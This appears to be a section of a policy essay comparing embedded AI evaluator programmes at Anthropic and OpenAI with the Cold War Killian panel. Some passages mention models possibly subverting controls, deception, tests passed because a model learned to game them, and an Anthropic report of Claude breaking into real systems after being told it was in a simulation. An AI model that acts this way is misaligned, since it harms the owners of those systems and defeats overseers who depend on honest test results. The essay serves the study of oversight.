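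*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, and the differences show why a second reader is useful. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. In private, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was true, but it implied more confidence that the pace had not doubled than the private evidence supported.

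OpenAI announced its version on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed up four organisations, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes behaviour during training and in the company's own use of its models.
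- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors are less free to publish than the word "independent" might suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

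Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another restriction. The team will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The publication ban is a serious limit for anyone interested in foresight, because a company's unreleased models are usually the best guide to what it will release next.

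Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group. She objected that the assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four teams seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that it expected to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors could ask to speak to people who had not already been approved. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz considers the programme welcome but well short of Altman's promise, which seems fair.

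### The 1950s in arguments about AI

Writers on AI have used the early Cold War to argue both for better warning and for restraint. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution essay, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) group Sputnik with DeepSeek, the Chinese AI that startled Washington in 2025. They argue that in both cases Americans were surprised less by the technology than by who had built it. They also cite the Soviet atomic test of 1949, which came about four years before mid-1953, the most probable date given in the CIA memorandum of July 1948 that they refer to. They overstate the gap as at least five years.

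Their advice goes beyond counting a rival's weapons. They think the greatest danger may be failing to foresee how people will use a technology and what it will later do to society. They also point out that a surprise becomes "strategic" partly because policymakers choose to respond to it on a large scale. Sputnik, for example, did not force the United States to adopt any particular missile programme.

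Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, used the missile gap as a warning in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). He compared the American scientists who feared a German atomic bomb with the analysts, including Daniel Ellsberg of RAND, who later feared a Soviet lead in missiles. Both groups believed they were racing a dangerous enemy and helped to speed up weapons programmes after that enemy had decided against a similar effort. Belfield advised people worried about AI to check that a race exists before joining it. His account of the missile gap fits the later evidence about the SS-6, but it is less clear that the comparison fits AI, where Chinese companies have released competitive models that anybody can examine.

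The companies have preferred a different precedent. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison below with the Killian and Gaither panels is this report's own.

### How the new bodies compare with the Killian panel

| | Killian panel | UN panel | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secret facts | American agencies and the Soviet government | Companies and governments | Anthropic | OpenAI |
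| What the outsiders see | Nearly all American secrets, but few Soviet ones | Existing research, with no stated right to secrets | Internal tools and data, with employee-like access | Selected models, records and staff |
| New measurements | Proposed the U-2 | Not its main task | Can investigate from inside | Can run tests within an agreed scope |
| Who must answer | Named agencies, by order of the NSC | Nobody | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside OpenAI; one board committee gets Transluce's full findings |
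| Dated forecasts | Yes, depending on what Washington did | Not required | Mostly judges risk at a given date | Mostly judges existing models |

Unlike Killian's scientists, METR's team at Anthropic can question the people who build the models it is worried about. The decisive facts about Soviet bombers were in the Soviet Union, where a security clearance gave the scientists no access. But nobody yet knows how an AI model will behave before training it. An aerial photograph can show whether bombers are at an airfield today, while even reviewers with complete access to a laboratory must rely partly on judgment to predict how its next model will behave. METR reported that much of the private evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

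Giving outsiders access to internal records has already turned up new facts, once by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, after being told that it was in a simulation. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. In August, assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside group, led Anthropic's staff to notice a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

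Killian's panel was better placed to get answers, because the NSC ordered departments to reply to it. Anthropic seems to have revised at least one report after METR's criticism, but no public authority required it to. The UN panel can present its findings to every government, but none has to reply.

None of the bodies described here both has inside access and publishes dated forecasts. The forecasting institute gives dates but relies on what its participants happen to know, while METR sees secret evidence but mostly judges whether risk was low at a particular time. The missile gap is an uncomfortable parallel to the October review. The United States escaped a disarming attack around 1960 mainly because the Soviet Union had few missiles, not because SAC was well protected. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they are not yet very capable, a government would want to know when that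 will stop being true.

### What a Killian-style panel could do

The argument for copying the Killian panel is strongest for a group that identifies missing facts and proposes ways to get them. The panel's request for "hard facts" led to better estimates than its timetable did. A government could appoint a few dozen people, give them security clearances and a legal right to question AI companies, and ask them to report to someone able to act.

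Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But a model could cause harm earlier, while the company is using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge from the model alone. A panel could therefore ask for tests at fixed points during training, or for regular figures on how much research AI is doing without human help.

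Such a panel could also make forecasts that people can check within months. If it had a company's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, it could give a probability that the figure would exceed 2.5 by a stated date. It could fix the method of calculation in advance and later report whether the figure had passed 2.5, even if the exact number stayed secret. After a few rounds, the government would have some idea of how far to trust the panel. Eisenhower had no such record for the Gaither panel, which made only one forecast.

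The new panel could be worth its cost without a proposal as good as the U-2. Killian's scientists made 73 recommendations, and some, such as boron fuels, were useless. A government that appointed another panel should expect some of its recommendations to be useless too.

### Secret evidence and interested experts

Private companies hold most of the evidence, and a president cannot simply order them to cooperate as he could order the Air Force. The companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic argues that publishing everything would help malicious users and reveal commercially sensitive details about training. A panel that depends on the companies' permission may lose access if it asks awkward questions.

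A legal right of access would solve part of this problem. A secret report to a government could also include evidence that a public one has to leave out, so the official making the decision would not have to rely on a redacted version. But the public would still be unable to examine the report's conclusions, as was the case with the Gaither Report.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a deeper reason to worry about that. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, as there are for auditing a company's accounts. A model's good score on a safety test may only mean that it learned in training to pass such tests. An AI auditor's verdict is therefore largely an opinion, and other researchers need to see the evidence to improve on it. A panel could partly meet her objection by publishing its methods, as many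 anonymised examples as possible, and a description of everything it withheld. It could not fully meet the objection if the most informative evidence was also the most dangerous to release.

The experts' ties to the industry are just as hard to avoid. Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar relationships would have to withdraw from an audit. Goodfire's ties could have become much closer, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz says Goodfire turned the offer down.

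Few people understand a secret technology without having worked near it. Killian's panel relied on weapons scientists with a stake in testing, and a U.S. National Research Council panel on technology warning had the same difficulty in 2005. *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005) lists two panel members from Raytheon, one from Boeing and a retired Lockheed employee, along with many academics. The council sent the draft to outside reviewers, who did not have to endorse its conclusions.

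Some of the new arrangements include sensible precautions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI provides the computing and must approve the staff. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. METR has also published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which is some evidence of independence, though friendly critics may still overlook assumptions they share with the company. A government panel could add experts from other fields. It could also assign one group to argue that estimates of the danger are too high and another to argue that they are too low, whereas Team B argued only one side.

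### Speed and authority

AI may change too fast for a panel of any kind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". About eleven months passed between the start of the Killian panel's work and the council's review of the agencies' answers. If AI were progressing at twice its earlier speed, it would advance as far in eleven months as it once did in nearly two years. An annual UN report may be too slow for the same reason.

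This objection is strong against a single report with a long timetable but weaker against a panel that keeps working. Land's group settled on an aircraft within about two months, and its members stayed on as advisers. The embedded teams also work on short schedules. A panel could publish an update whenever a new model changed its estimate. The hardest part would probably be persuading a government to respond as quickly, since faster measurement helps little if a ministry needs a year to act on the result.

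A panel also needs a client with the power to act on its advice. Killian's panel reported to the president, but nobody has comparable power over AI companies in several countries, and the companies can end their voluntary arrangements. Gyges points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei's comparison with bank supervision therefore leaves out the supervisor's main advantage, which is that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

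But the Killian panel had no authority either. Its influence came from Eisenhower's backing and the council's demand for written replies, and a national government could provide both for a panel examining the companies within its borders. Some of the companies have already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A law could turn that pledge into a duty to admit a panel and answer it within, say, 60 days, without giving the panel power to stop anything. Other countries would have to decide whether to trust an American panel's summary, and the UN panel might help by comparing several such reports.

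Having a powerful client also carries risks. A president might appoint people who share his views, ignore the panel's findings, or keep them from Congress. Rules about membership cannot guarantee that a president will question a panel as carefully as Eisenhower did.

### A false gap with China

The most dangerous mistake would be a repeat of the missile gap. An expert panel might announce that China was about to overtake the United States, and American companies might use the warning to justify cutting back on safety work. Chinese leaders could take the American response as proof that they had to hurry too. Even if the estimate was wrong, the warning would have helped create the race it described.

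A panel could reduce this risk by separating three questions that people confused in the 1950s: what a rival could build, what it has decided to build, and what it has now. It would also have some better evidence than the Gaither panel did, because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish many of their models, which American researchers can run and test. Americans in the 1950s could not test a Soviet Bison bomber this way. However, published models give no reliable picture of unreleased or military systems, and a count of computer chips would show only what China might be able to train. Treating that count as a forecast would repeat the error the agencies made with possible Soviet production.

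A panel could also underestimate a rival. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, DeepSeek shocked American officials because they had assumed that China could not produce advanced, competitive AI. A panel that aimed only to calm people might have confirmed that assumption and been as wrong as the experts who did not expect a Soviet bomb until the 1950s. A panel should state in advance what evidence would change its mind in either direction.

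Publishing corrections would matter as much as making them. Eisenhower could not show Congress the photographs that had undercut claims of a bomber gap. If secret evidence showed that China was further behind in AI than the public believed, a president would face a similar choice between protecting the source and easing the pressure to race. Before starting work, a panel could agree with the intelligence agencies on a form in which it may publish such a finding.
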